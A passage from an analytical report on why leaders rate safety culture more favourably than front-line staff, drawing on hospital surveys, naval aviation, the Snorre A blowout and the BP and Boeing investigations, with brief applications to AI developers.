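| Handoffs and information exchange | 65 | 65 | 62 | 0 |
| Average | 81 | 67 | 65 | 14 |

As in the earlier study, managers and staff disagree most about management and the treatment of mistakes, but they agree about handoffs, when one shift or unit passes a patient to another. Similar shares of managers (64%) and nurses (61%) said they had reported at least one event in the past year. But 80% of managers rated their own unit's safety as excellent or very good, compared with 59% of nurses.

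The groups differed more on some individual statements than their average scores suggest. For example, 90% of managers and 71% of nurses said that people with more authority are usually open to safety concerns raised by staff, and 65% of managers and 42% of nurses disagreed that hospital management takes an interest in safety only after something has gone wrong.

The differences are wider still when AHRQ sorts the answers by place of work. In administration, 80% of answers about hospital management's support for safety were positive, compared with 49% in intensive care. But answers about handoffs were more positive in intensive care (65%) than in administration (61%).

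These figures probably understate the gap between nurses' and senior leaders' views. Supervisors in the 92-hospital study answered more like front-line staff than like senior managers, so including them probably lowers the managers' average. The merged category also hides whether physicians in senior leadership still agree with other physicians, because many of these leaders presumably listed themselves as managers.

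The 5-point gap is based on problematic answers and the 14-point gap on positive ones, so the two figures don't show that the gap has grown. Even results from AHRQ's own questionnaire are hard to compare over time. On the 2004 version, administrators and managers once averaged 70% positive and nurses 60%, across more than 360 hospitals. The gap is now four points larger, but the questionnaire's wording has changed.

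Press Ganey uses a third questionnaire and finds the same ordering. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals’ safety culture gap* reports its 2023 results, from more than a million employees of about 200 health systems. Senior managers scored 4.53 and registered nurses 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, a difference of 14.5 points when converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Security staff scored lowest, at 3.91.

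This gap appears to have narrowed slightly. Becker's Hospital Review reported that in the 2022 data, covering 813,900 workers, senior managers' overall score fell by 0.04 while the scores of clinical and nonclinical staff rose. The average for all staff rose from 3.96 in 2021 to 4.01 in 2023. These changes are small compared with a gap of 0.58, and part of the narrowing came from leaders becoming more pessimistic.

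Two European studies also found that managers saw safety more positively than staff, but they provide little evidence about the size of the gap. In *Differences between professionals’ views on patient safety culture* (Liukka, Hupli and Turunen, 2021), 374 people at one Finnish health organisation completed AHRQ's older questionnaire in 2016, a response rate of 27%. Managers were the most positive group on 7 of the 12 dimensions, and all their answers about openness of communication were positive. Among practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, fewer than half of the answers about management's support for safety were positive. But only 23 of the respondents were managers, so each accounted for more than four percentage points of the managers' result.

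Skaar, Leonardsen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring demographic and organisational variations in patient safety culture*, surveyed operating theatre staff at six Norwegian hospitals in 2021 and 2022. They emailed 1,230 people and received 217 replies (about 18%), with a response rate under 7% in one of the three hospital groups. Unit leaders and administrators gave the most positive answers on nearly every measure. Their odds of giving a better overall safety rating were ten times those of surgeons, five times those of anaesthetists and four times those of nurse anaesthetists. Odds make these differences look somewhat larger than percentages would. For example, if half of the surgeons had rated safety at least "good", ten times the odds would mean that 91% of unit leaders and administrators had done so. Even that figure is very uncertain, because the sample included only 19 unit leaders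 and administrators.

In the Norwegian survey, 30.8% of staff without leadership duties answered "I don't know" about the reporting of safety events, compared with 3% of those with such duties. Skaar and colleagues treated these answers as missing, so the percentages of positive answers on that subject cover nearly all the leaders but only the staff who felt able to judge.

The same pattern appears in medical offices as in hospitals and nursing homes. In more than 800 American medical offices, staff, including physicians and nurses, rated their safety training and the openness of communication much lower than managers did.

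### Where the pattern breaks

The clearest apparent reversal comes from the 2013 survey of six Shanghai hospitals (1,272 replies, a 75% response rate). On psychological safety, 11.4% of managers' answers were problematic, compared with 7.0% of physicians' and 6.5% of nurses'. The managers seemed less confident than the physicians and nurses that staff could question authority or report incidents freely.

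The reversal is fragile, however. Only 47 managers took part, so 11.4% represents about five people. After adjustment for hospital, sex, education and length of service, managers were more positive about psychological safety than all other staff. The adjusted analysis used average scores, whereas the original percentages counted only negative answers. The results may differ because a few managers were very critical even though the group's average was high.

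Managers answered the Shanghai questionnaire more favorably overall than front-line staff did. Their rate of problematic responses was 11.8%, compared with 14.6% for physicians and 13.2% for nurses. Fear of blame was far higher in all three groups than in American hospitals, and higher among nurses (81%) than managers (68%). The study counted only administrators as managers and grouped heads of clinical departments with the physicians and nurses, which may have made the gap look larger or smaller than it would have under the American definition.

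A larger survey by some of the same researchers did not reproduce the reversal. In *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2018) report on 4,121 valid questionnaires collected from 54 hospitals in 2015, which were 87% of those handed out. After adjustment, physicians had the highest overall problematic rate (10.19%) and managers had the lowest (7.45%). Physicians were also relatively negative about psychological safety. Hospital employees or local health officials distributed and collected the questionnaires. This may have raised the response rate, but it may also have made some people more careful about what they wrote.

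*Patient Safety Climate* (Nelson, Stone and colleagues, 2011) reports a different kind of exception. It compares the views of two people in each of about 130 California hospitals in 2008: the infection preventionist, who leads the work against hospital-acquired infections, and the quality director, who usually sits in or close to the senior leadership. The researchers expected the infection preventionists to be more critical, but the preventionists rated senior managers' engagement with safety higher than the quality directors did (21.4 versus 20.4 on a scale from 5 to 25).

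Quality directors scored only a fifth of a point per statement lower than infection preventionists on the first scale. On a second scale, about executives' leadership on safety and infections, quality directors were more positive on four of the five statements, although the difference in total scores could have been due to chance. The infection preventionists answered online and the quality directors by telephone. People tend to answer more positively by telephone, which might explain the quality directors' higher marks on the second scale but cannot explain their lower marks on the first.

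Neither group consisted of ordinary front-line staff, so this result does not contradict the surveys that compared nurses with executives. Among the infection preventionists, higher rank still went with a more favorable view, as it usually does. Those who directed their department scored senior managers' engagement at 21.8, and the others scored it at 20.5. The study shows that people close to the top can be more critical of senior managers than specialists further away.

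Leaders at two Canadian health care organisations also disagreed among themselves. *Safety perceptions of health care leaders* (Goldstein, Nyce and Van Den Kerkhof, 2017) found that medical and nursing leaders consistently saw a weaker safety culture than board members and administrative leaders did. If a hospital put all of these leaders in one category, the measured gap between leaders and front-line staff would depend on how many of each kind of leader replied.

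### The comparison with naval aviation

Naval aviation is a high-reliability organisation at least as hierarchical as any hospital, so it is a test of whether leaders in such organisations inevitably see the safety climate as better than the people below them do.

*Differences in Safety Climate between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators* compared how staff at the 15 California hospitals and aviators from 226 naval squadrons answered 23 similar questions. The problematic rate was 5.6% among the aviators and 17.5% among hospital staff. Among staff in high-hazard areas such as emergency departments and operating rooms, where the work is more like flying, the rate was 20.9%.

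The 2007 comparison repeated the earlier one with more hospitals. Researchers asked staff in the 97 hospitals and everyone in 35 squadrons 16 comparable questions. On average, the safety climate was three times better among the aviators, who were more positive on every question. The difference was larger when the comparison included only hazardous hospital areas. Naval commanders' answers were also closer to those of their front-line personnel than hospital managers' answers were to those of their front-line staff.

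The navy's ranks were so close partly because its low rates of problematic answers leave little room for a gap, whatever commanders know about daily work. If only 5.6% of aviators' answers are problematic, as in the earlier survey, the gap can hardly exceed 5.6 points even if commanders report no problems. A gap as large as the one in the 92 hospitals would require commanders to give almost no problematic answers.

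Even so, the result suggests that a wide gap between leaders and front-line staff isn't inevitable. Naval aviation has a steep hierarchy and powerful commanders, yet its leaders and front-line personnel gave similar answers. Hospitals can also achieve a climate as good as the navy's. One hospital matched the navy's average, and on 13 of the 16 questions at least one hospital did better than the navy. These hospital results measure overall climate rather than the gap, but the two are linked because a hospital where few people report problems can have only a small gap.

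The navy also had a much higher response rate, 82%, compared with 41% in the ordinary hospitals and 50% in the Veterans Affairs hospitals. A higher response rate limits how much a result can be distorted by nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who do not reply differ from those who do. If 15% of the answers received are problematic, the true figure for the whole workforce could be anywhere from 6% to 65% at a response rate of 41%, but only from 12% to 30% at a rate of 82%.

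The extremes are unlikely, but the hospital figures depend much more on who chose to reply than the military figures do. A high response rate can also mislead in a military setting, because people may feel obliged to take part and to give the answer their commander would like. If junior personnel did so, the survey would understate how much their opinions differ from their commanders'.

### How large and how consistent the gap is

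Managers' more favourable view of safety is among the most consistent findings in this field. The PSCHO, AHRQ's questionnaire and Press Ganey's survey all show the gap, and it appears in the United States, China, Finland and Norway. These results are less independent than they look, because several of the PSCHO studies share researchers as well as questions, but AHRQ's and Press Ganey's figures come from different organisations and hundreds of thousands of other respondents. The gap reverses only on single topics or between unusual pairs of jobs, and no survey described here found that senior managers rated safety worse overall than front-line staff did.

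The gap between managers and front-line staff is moderate when averaged over a whole questionnaire. Front-line staff in the 92 American hospitals gave 1.4 times as many problematic answers as senior managers, and the ratio was the same between physicians and managers in the 54 Chinese hospitals. Fewer than a fifth of front-line answers in the American study were problematic, so the two groups described their hospitals in broadly similar ways.

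The gap varies widely around its average. In AHRQ's data, it ranges from zero on handoffs to 22 percentage points on management's support for safety. In the 92-hospital study, it ranges from less than one point among physicians to almost eight among nurses. A leader who knows only that the typical gap is about five points will therefore badly underestimate it on whether people get punished for their mistakes, where staff and leaders differ most sharply.

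The survey of 92 hospitals gives the best estimate, because the researchers chose the hospitals at random, invited every senior manager and counted them separately from supervisors. However, it is more than twenty years old. Figures from AHRQ and Press Ganey indicate that the gap has lasted, but hospitals volunteer their results to AHRQ, and Press Ganey's data come from its own clients.

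## Do survey scores, or the gaps between them, predict harm?

Hospitals whose front-line staff report a better safety climate tend to have fewer complications and readmissions, but the link is modest and many studies do not find it. In the few studies that separate senior managers from front-line staff, managers' answers predict harm less well than staff answers do. The main hospital studies were not designed to test whether the gap between the two groups predicts anything beyond what the front-line score predicts.

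### Complications in 91 hospitals

In *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals*, Singer, Lin and colleagues (2009) compared results from the 2004 survey, which had shown the five-point gap between managers and staff, with complications among Medicare patients at 91 of the hospitals in 2005. They counted complications using AHRQ's Patient Safety Indicators, which are rules for finding probable complications, such as bed sores, bleeding after surgery and infections, in hospitals' billing records.

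The researchers combined the indicators into one count for each hospital, adjusted it for how ill the patients were, and fitted a negative binomial regression. This is a model for counts that vary more between hospitals than chance alone would produce. In simplified form,

log(expected complications) = a + b × climate score + controls

where b shows how strongly complications rise or fall with the climate score. If the score were the percentage of problematic answers and b were 0.02, each extra point would raise expected complications by about 2%, and ten extra points would raise them by 22%.

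Hospitals with a better overall safety climate had fewer complications. So did hospitals where staff felt less shame and blame over mistakes, and AHRQ's *Hospitals with better safety climates have fewer events* adds that the link was strong for bed sores. When the researchers measured front-line staff and senior managers separately, better scores from front-line staff predicted fewer complications, but better scores from managers did not. The results for overall climate and for shame and blame were statistically significant at the 5% level, but that does not show how much difference a better climate makes. A later study of readmissions gives a clearer idea of the size of that difference.

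### Readmissions after heart attack and heart failure

In *Perceptions of Hospital Safety Climate and Incidence of Readmission*, Hansen, Williams and Singer (2011) surveyed staff at 67 American hospitals between July 2006 and May 2007. They compared the answers with the share of Medicare patients who were back in hospital within 30 days of discharge, mostly in the following year. Checking a patient's medicines and explaining them properly before discharge may prevent a return, and the researchers expected such careful work to be more common where the safety climate was good.

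The readmission rates came from the federal government, which adjusts them for patients' age, sex and other illnesses:

adjusted rate = (predicted rate ÷ expected rate) × national rate

The predicted rate reflects the hospital's own record, and the expected rate is what an average hospital would have with the same patients. If a hospital's predicted rate is 22%, its expected rate 20% and the national rate 24%, its adjusted rate is 26.4%.

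The table shows how many percentage points the readmission rate rose for each extra percentage point of problematic answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Whose answers | Heart attack | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.23) | 0.16 (0.02 to 0.30) |
| Front-line staff | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.22) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.29) |
| Senior managers | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.08) | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.14) |

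A hospital with ten points fewer problematic answers would therefore have about 16 fewer readmissions per 1,000 heart failure patients, from an average of 240. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30. Ten points is also a large difference in climate. In *An Overview of Patient Safety Climate in the VA*, which covers 30 Veterans Affairs hospitals, the best and worst hospitals were less than 12 points apart. (The readmission paper labels its coefficients "standardized", which would imply smaller effects, but its text interprets them as percentage points, and the narrow confidence intervals fit that reading better.)

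The study found no significant link for pneumonia. Hansen and colleagues suggest that pneumonia patients need less teaching before they go home, so a careless discharge does them less harm.

Answers from different professions predicted different outcomes. Physicians' answers were related to heart attack readmissions on 6 of the survey's 12 dimensions, and nurses' answers on none. For heart failure readmissions, nurses' answers were related on 4 dimensions and physicians' on 1. This may be because heart attack outcomes depend heavily on treatment in hospital, whereas heart failure patients must manage their illness at home, and nurses do much of the work of preparing them. If so, people are best at judging the part of the work they do themselves.

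### How much worse are managers' answers?

Front-line staff's answers predicted readmissions and senior managers' did not, but the difference between the two groups is less certain than that result suggests. For heart attacks, the coefficients differ by 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.12 if the two estimates are treated as independent. For heart failure, they differ by 0.10, with a margin of 0.15. In both cases, the true difference could be zero. This is only a rough check, because the estimates come from the same hospitals and are not really independent. The individual dimensions show the same pattern as the totals, with 11 of 24 possible links significant for front-line staff and 3 of 24 for senior managers.

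Hospitals also have few senior managers, which makes their average score noisier and weakens any measured association with harm. Suppose 2% of the variation in answers lies between hospitals, and 120 front-line staff and 30 senior managers reply at each. The reliability of the average would be 0.71 for staff and 0.38 for managers. In a simple regression, the estimated coefficient shrinks in proportion to the score's reliability, so a true effect of 0.16 would show up as 0.11 for staff and 0.06 for managers, even if both groups judged safety equally well.

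Managers may well know less about daily care, but these studies cannot show whether that is why their answers predict harm less well or whether their answers are just noisier. Either way, anyone who wants to predict harm should rely more on front-line answers than on managers' answers.

### Studies that found little or nothing

*The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test in 30 Veterans Affairs hospitals, which found no significant relationship between overall climate and the Patient Safety Indicators. Front-line answers again matched complications more closely than senior managers' answers did. Five links between individual dimensions and complications were significant, including one between fear of blame and bed sores. But the study covered 11 dimensions and 13 complications, and if the researchers tested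 all 143 pairs, chance alone would produce about seven significant results.

This study does not refute the one with 91 hospitals. With 30 hospitals, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant, compared with about 0.21 for 91 hospitals. A modest relationship could exist in both groups and be significant only in the larger one.

Vikan and colleagues reviewed 34 studies from hospitals and other health services, and in 26 of them better scores went with fewer adverse events (harm caused by care rather than by the illness). This count overstates the evidence for the surveys, because a study could count as positive if any part of the questionnaire was related to any kind of harm. One study of 44 neonatal intensive care units counted as positive although safety climate was related to only one of nine outcomes, infections acquired in care. A researcher who tests 12 unrelated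 survey dimensions against a single outcome has a 46% chance of finding at least one statistically significant link even if no real link exists.

The reviewers rated only seven of the studies "good". Two of these found no overall association. A third, covering 600 hospitals, found fewer deaths where the climate was better, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for nurses' working environment. A study of 171 hospitals also found no relationship with deaths. In a study of 49 hospitals, surgical patients had fewer serious complications where the climate was better, but no fewer deaths or readmissions. The readmissions result is hard to reconcile with Hansen and colleagues' findings unless surgical patients are readmitted for different reasons.

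An earlier review, from 2013, pooled ten studies and found no significant association. Overall, the evidence makes a weak relationship more likely than none, because most studies that find an association find it in the expected direction. But journals are more likely to publish such findings.

### Cause, consequence and poor counts of harm

Nearly all of these studies are cross-sectional, which means they compare different hospitals at about the same time instead of following the same hospitals as their climate changes. A poor climate may lead to injuries, but the reverse may also be true. Nurses who have just seen a patient die after a preventable error will probably rate their hospital lower than they would have a month before.

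Measuring the safety climate before counting harm does only a little to rule out reverse causation, in which earlier harm affects survey answers. In Vikan and colleagues' review, 15% of the studies counted harm only after the survey, while 48% measured both over the same period. Hansen and colleagues argue that their one-year delay deals with reverse causation, but a hospital with many readmissions in 2008 probably had many in 2005 too, and its staff could have had those earlier patients in mind when they answered in 2006.

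A third factor could also produce both low scores and harm. A hospital short of nurses may have discouraged staff and more bed sores, and its survey score would then predict the bed sores without causing them. This may not matter to an organisation that only wants a warning, but it matters a great deal to one that plans to reduce harm by improving its score.

The best evidence that safety climate affects harm would come from hospitals whose climate changed. One study in the review measured climate and surgical complications at eight hospitals before and after an intervention, and found that complications fell more where climate scores rose more (a correlation of 0.71). But the intervention could have improved climate and surgery separately, and eight hospitals is a very small sample.

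The counts of harm are unreliable as well. *Quantity Over Quality*, a critique of hospital quality measures, reports that several Patient Safety Indicators are poorly or inversely related to other measures of quality, and that many are only moderately accurate at detecting real safety events. Random mistakes in billing records make a true relationship between survey scores and harm harder to see, and systematic ones can reverse it, because a hospital that records complications carefully will look more dangerous than one that overlooks them.

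Staff reports have the same weakness. In one study in Vikan and colleagues' review, units with better scores for management support reported more falls, possibly because staff there were more willing to report them. About a fifth of the reviewed studies asked nurses to estimate how often patients were harmed, often in the same questionnaire that asked about the climate. A nurse who is unhappy at work may answer both sets of questions negatively, which would create an association between climate and harm even if the two were unrelated.

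In *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital*, Liston, O'Connor and Ward (2023) compared a survey, a chart review and staff incident reports from one Irish intensive care unit. In the survey, 98% of respondents rated patient safety as at least "good". Before the survey, reviewers had examined the charts of ten patients from two weeks in February 2022 and found 16 adverse events, 15 of which caused temporary harm that needed treatment but did not prolong the patient's stay. Staff had reported only ten events affecting patients across the whole unit in all of February.

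The overall rating also did not reflect complaints that staff made elsewhere in the same survey. On a statement that hospital management seems interested in safety only after something goes wrong, 58% of answers were unfavourable to management. Staff were also much less likely than those in AHRQ's comparison database to say that colleagues speak up when someone senior does something unsafe. The unit's figures show that a unit can have a favourable rating even when patients are often harmed, but they cannot show whether 16 events in ten charts is unusually many, because intensive care patients often suffer complications.

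An AI developer would probably face the same difficulty with incident counts. A team that reads its models' logs carefully will record more misbehaviour than one that does not, so a rise in recorded incidents could result from a better safety climate.

### Does the gap add anything to the front-line score?

AHRQ found that hospitals with the widest gaps between managers and front-line staff had the worst climates, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that the gap itself is a danger sign. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because the gap is calculated partly from the front-line score, and the pattern's strength depends on how managers' rates vary from one hospital to another.

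The correlation between the gap and the front-line rate is

(1 − rk) / √(1 + k² − 2rk)

where k is the spread of managers' rates across hospitals divided by the spread of front-line rates, and r is the correlation between the two rates. The table gives some examples.

| Managers' rates across hospitals | k | r | Correlation of gap with front-line rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 0 | – | 1.00 |
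| Vary half as much as staff's and partly follow them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Vary as much as staff's but are unrelated to them | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Vary as much as staff's and partly follow them | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Even in the last row, hospitals with poor front-line scores tend to have wide gaps. Chance strengthens this link, because if a few unusually critical nurses happen to reply at one hospital, their answers both worsen its front-line score and widen its gap.

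To find out whether the gap adds anything, a researcher would have to include both measures in one model:

harm = a + b × front-line rate + c × gap

Because the gap is the difference between the two rates, this is the same as

harm = a + (b + c) × front-line rate − c × managers' rate

The gap predicts extra harm only if, among hospitals with the same front-line score, those whose managers report fewer problems harm more patients. Suppose front-line staff at two hospitals report problems in 20% of their answers, while managers report them in 8% at the first hospital and 16% at the second. If unaware managers leave problems unsolved, the first hospital should harm more patients. But the second hospital's managers might know of dangers that staff cannot see, such as a failing budget. In that case, the second hospital would be more dangerous despite its smaller gap.

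Hansen and colleagues analysed front-line staff and senior managers in separate models, so their results do not show whether the gap between the two groups' scores predicts harm. Singer, Lin and colleagues come closer to testing this, because some of their models included separate measures for the two groups. If both measures were in the same model, the lack of a significant result for managers means that the gap added nothing detectable beyond staff scores. With only 91 hospitals and noisy scores for managers, the study could easily have missed a small effect. None of the 34 studies in Vikan and colleagues' table is listed as using the gap to predict harm.

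Some researchers have tested whether agreement among staff matters as well as their average score. *Safety climate, safety climate strength, and length of stay in the NICU* found the lowest odds of infection in neonatal units where staff agreed closely but relatively few of their answers were positive, which is not what one would expect if a good climate prevents infections. For deaths and chronic lung disease, the combination of agreement and score made no clinically meaningful difference. In a national sample of American hospitals, Lyon's *The Missing Link* (2007) found that neither the level of safety climate nor agreement about it predicted injuries to staff or patients' outcomes after surgery. Disagreement among staff is also different from a gap between ranks, because nurses may disagree sharply with one another while their average score matches that of the executives.

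This evidence does not establish that a hospital that already knows its front-line score should expect more harm if its managers are more optimistic than its front-line staff. The gap may still help identify what leaders do not know.

### The blowout on Snorre A

Surveys can also miss serious weaknesses, as happened on Snorre A, a floating oil and gas platform off Norway. In 2004 its operator, Statoil, lost control of a well while preparing to reuse the well's slot on the platform. Gas escaped from the seabed beneath the platform, and a spark could have ignited it. According to Industriminne, a Norwegian site on industrial history, the sea appeared to boil and a helicopter evacuated the emergency team. Thirty-five people stayed to bring the well under control.

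Staff on the Snorre A platform completed a safety culture survey a year before its gas blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout to see whether the results had given any warning. The survey results were favourable, but the investigations found extensive failings, including in Statoil's management system. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, blame a business culture that had made safety-critical work part of the pursuit of better performance.

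Hindsight explains some of the contrast. Investigators who know that a well has blown out look for failings until they find them, and a similar search might have found many failings on platforms that had no accident. This case shows that a good score does not rule out a disaster, but one case is not enough to estimate how often a good score precedes one.

The survey and the investigations may both have been accurate, but about different things. Wackers and Coeckelbergh credit the crew's imagination with preventing a catastrophe, so workers who described capable and committed colleagues may have been right. Staff can judge how their colleagues behave, but they may not notice a planning weakness that spans several departments, or a shortcut that everyone has come to regard as normal. This limitation is probably greater at AI developers, whose staff have less experience of which shortcuts lead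 to serious accidents.

*Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's national rail administration that used both questionnaires and interviews. The two methods gave different results, and Rolfsen, an organisational psychologist, concluded that questionnaires alone are not enough to assess a safety culture. This comparison does not depend on an accident investigation, so hindsight is less likely to have shaped it.

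## What can a gap between leaders and staff mean?

A gap between leaders and staff shows that the two groups answer differently, but not which of them is right. Leaders are sometimes out of touch, but the same gap can have other causes, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, if bad news doesn't reach leaders, the company needs another way to pass it on, whereas if staff have never heard of a safeguard that works, someone only needs to tell them about it.

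### Three disagreements in one score

Leaders and staff at an AI developer can disagree about how dangerous the technology is, whether the company's safeguards are adequate, and whether people can raise a concern and be heard. An average over a whole questionnaire mixes these three disagreements. The table shows the perception gap, in percentage points, at three imaginary developers.

| Developer | Danger of the technology | Adequacy of safeguards | Speaking up and being heard | Average gap |
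|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| C | −20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Three companies could each report a ten-point gap between leaders and staff for different reasons. At company A, staff think the models are more dangerous than their leaders do, but everyone agrees about how the company is run. At company B, staff are afraid to speak up, and their leaders have not noticed. At company C, leaders worry more than staff about the technology and less about the company's handling of it.

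Leaders and staff can disagree about danger, safeguards or fear of speaking up, and each disagreement calls for different evidence. Views about danger are largely forecasts of events that are rare or have never happened, so both groups may be reasonable and neither can prove its case. Safeguards are easier to check, because an outsider can find out whether a team ran its tests and what the tests missed. Staff are the best witnesses to their own fear of speaking up, since a leader who says nobody is afraid is guessing how other people feel. Whether the fear is justified depends on what happened to people who spoke up.

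Disagreement about danger can also look like disagreement about safeguards. Suppose an engineer and an executive agree that the company's tests would catch nine dangerous models in ten. The engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the next model is dangerous, and the executive thinks the chance is 0.1%. The risk that a dangerous model gets through is

chance that the model is dangerous × chance that the tests miss it

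which is 1% for the engineer and 0.01% for the executive. One will call the tests inadequate and the other will call them ample, although they agree exactly on how well the tests work.

### The investigations at BP and Boeing

Two engineering companies provide much richer evidence about such gaps than a survey alone. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, BP set up an independent panel of 11 people under James Baker, a former secretary of state. The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, covers all five of BP's American refineries. It deals with process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions) rather than personal safety (such as preventing falls and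 car accidents).

The panel found no suitable questionnaire, so it wrote one with 65 statements. A research firm gave it to workers at all five refineries over two weeks in May 2006. The survey was anonymous, the panel promised not to report on any group of fewer than 15 people, and the president of the main union appeared in a video encouraging workers to take part. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 replied (72%). The panel and its staff also interviewed more than 700 people and read over 340,000 pages of documents, and its consultants inspected safety systems on site.

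The table compares operators, who run the equipment, with the managers of refinery operations. Each cell gives the percentage of operators' responses that were problematic, then the percentage for managers, with the gap in brackets.

| Statement | Texas City | Toledo | Cherry Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an incident, management cares more about correcting hazards than about blame | 46, 17 (29) | 50, 5 (45) | 7, 0 (7) |
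| I can challenge refinery management on process safety without fear | 43, 22 (21) | 52, 24 (28) | 14, 10 (4) |
| The culture here encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 23, 7 (16) | 30, 7 (23) | 1, 5 (−4) |
| Process safety programmes have adequate funding | 25, 24 (1) | 30, 33 (−3) | 24, 15 (9) |

Of these four subjects, the gap at Texas City and Toledo was widest on blame and almost absent on funding. Full-time health, safety and environment staff were the most critical of funding, with 49% at Texas City and 63% at Toledo thinking it inadequate (the Toledo group had fewer than 25 members). They disagreed with both operators and managers, and a comparison of ranks alone would have missed this.

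These managers worked at the refineries. BP's executives in London and Chicago gave interviews but did not take the survey, so the table shows how far front-line workers differed from local managers, but not how far they differed from executives. The survey also came 14 months after the explosion, which may have changed the answers.

BP announced in January 2007 that it would carry out the panel's recommendations, as Reliable Plant reported. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on the company to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and to improve its incident reporting. Rodriguez (2011), in *The impact of the BP baker report*, surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years after the report. They considered the panel's findings relevant to other plants but said that few organisations had used the questionnaire it published.

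Congress ordered the Boeing inquiry in 2020, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, according to Koenig (2024). The results appear in the *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a February 2024 report from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Over about a year, experts from government and industry read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by the company and two unions. They also held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, from line workers to a member of Boeing's board.

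The expert panel observed a "disconnect" over safety culture between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company. Some interviewees, including employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf, doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation. But the panel used mainly qualitative methods and gave no percentages by rank in its findings, so nobody can tell whether the gap at Boeing was wider than the one at Toledo.

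The panel made 53 recommendations and gave Boeing six months to produce a plan. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* (2024) quotes the FAA's promise to hold the company "to the highest standard of safety". In a statement, the Senate Commerce Committee noted that Boeing had already agreed in a 2015 settlement to adopt a safety management system, and asked for one "with teeth".

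Investigators looked closely at both companies because people had died, so the cases cannot show how often a gap precedes an accident. Suppose 80% of companies heading for a serious accident have a wide gap, and so do 70% of all other companies. Four out of five accident investigations would then find a wide gap, but finding one beforehand would raise the estimated odds of an accident by only a seventh (0.80 ÷ 0.70 = 1.14). BP's refineries give another reason to be cautious about interpreting the gap, since Toledo had wider gaps than Texas City on the first three statements in the table. The cases are more useful for showing how a gap arises.

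### When leaders know too little

A gap can mean that bad news is not reaching leaders. Each BP refinery reported its figures to the level above, which combined them, so the head of the refining and marketing division could not see how a particular refinery was doing. The Baker Panel concluded that executives either did not receive warnings about individual refineries or did not act on them effectively. Workers at Texas City and Toledo said that some incidents went unreported because people feared the consequences or expected no response. BP's confidential hotline received two process safety concerns from the five refineries in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006.

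Kroll and colleagues list "no bad news" cultures among the conditions for disaster they see across the technology industry, but they argue from past accidents and did not measure any AI developer. *Identifying Organizational Cultures that Promote Patient Safety* found a weaker safety climate in more hierarchical American hospitals. We would expect this if hierarchy keeps bad news from reaching leaders, but the study did not track whether it did. If a gap between leaders and staff arises because bad news is filtered out on its way up, answers should grow more favourable with each step up the hierarchy, and concerns that staff remember raising should be missing from executives' papers.

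Filtering cannot be the whole explanation at BP, because managers at its Texas City refinery had the bad news in writing. Consultants reported on the refinery's cultural problems in January 2005, two months before the explosion, and the refinery's own safety plan for that year listed as a key risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months".

Boeing's staff often reported concerns, but mostly to their own managers, and the FAA panel could not confirm that managers recorded and resolved them systematically. An executive who read only the formal reports would have missed most of the concerns staff raised, even if nobody had meant to hide them.

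Leaders may also judge policies and intentions while staff judge daily practice. An executive who has approved a safety policy and budget has good reason to think the company takes safety seriously, but an engineer who recently had to skip a check may reasonably doubt it. If this explains the gap, the two groups should agree that a rule exists but disagree about whether people follow it under pressure. At Toledo, 54% of operators and 12% of operations managers rejected the statement that management showed its priorities "through actions and not just empty slogans". On whether operational pressure led to cutting corners, the figures were 49% and 14%.

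Boeing is an even clearer example. It had reorganised so that engineers who approve designs for the FAA would no longer answer to the managers whose designs they were judging. Some of these engineers told the panel that they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, although the problem looked solved on the organisation chart.

Even when leaders are right that practice is improving, they may overestimate how many people believe it. BP restarted Texas City slowly in 2006, delaying work so that minor safety problems could be fixed, and managers interviewed that May said workers now believed production would no longer come before safety. In the survey that month, 33% of operators and 37% of maintenance technicians said process safety came second to production in their own work group, compared with 7% of operations managers. Most workers did not say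 this, so the managers were partly right, but a large minority remained unconvinced.

### When staff know too little

Leaders sometimes know about protections that staff don't know about. Many workers at BP's Toledo refinery told the Baker Panel that the company had slashed the maintenance budget. Managers denied it, and documents showed that the budget had risen since 2002. The workers were wrong about the cuts, but they could still have been right that the refinery spent too little. A third of its operations managers also thought the process safety programmes were underfunded.

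If this explanation is correct, many staff should answer "don't know", and the gap should shrink once somebody tells them about the safeguard. The explanation applies best to safeguards that work without staff, such as software that monitors for attempts to copy an AI developer's model. A safeguard that depends on staff using it gives little protection if they have never heard of it. Most of the hourly workers interviewed at BP did not know that the hotline existed, so a manager who counted it as a safeguard was overestimating the refinery's defences.

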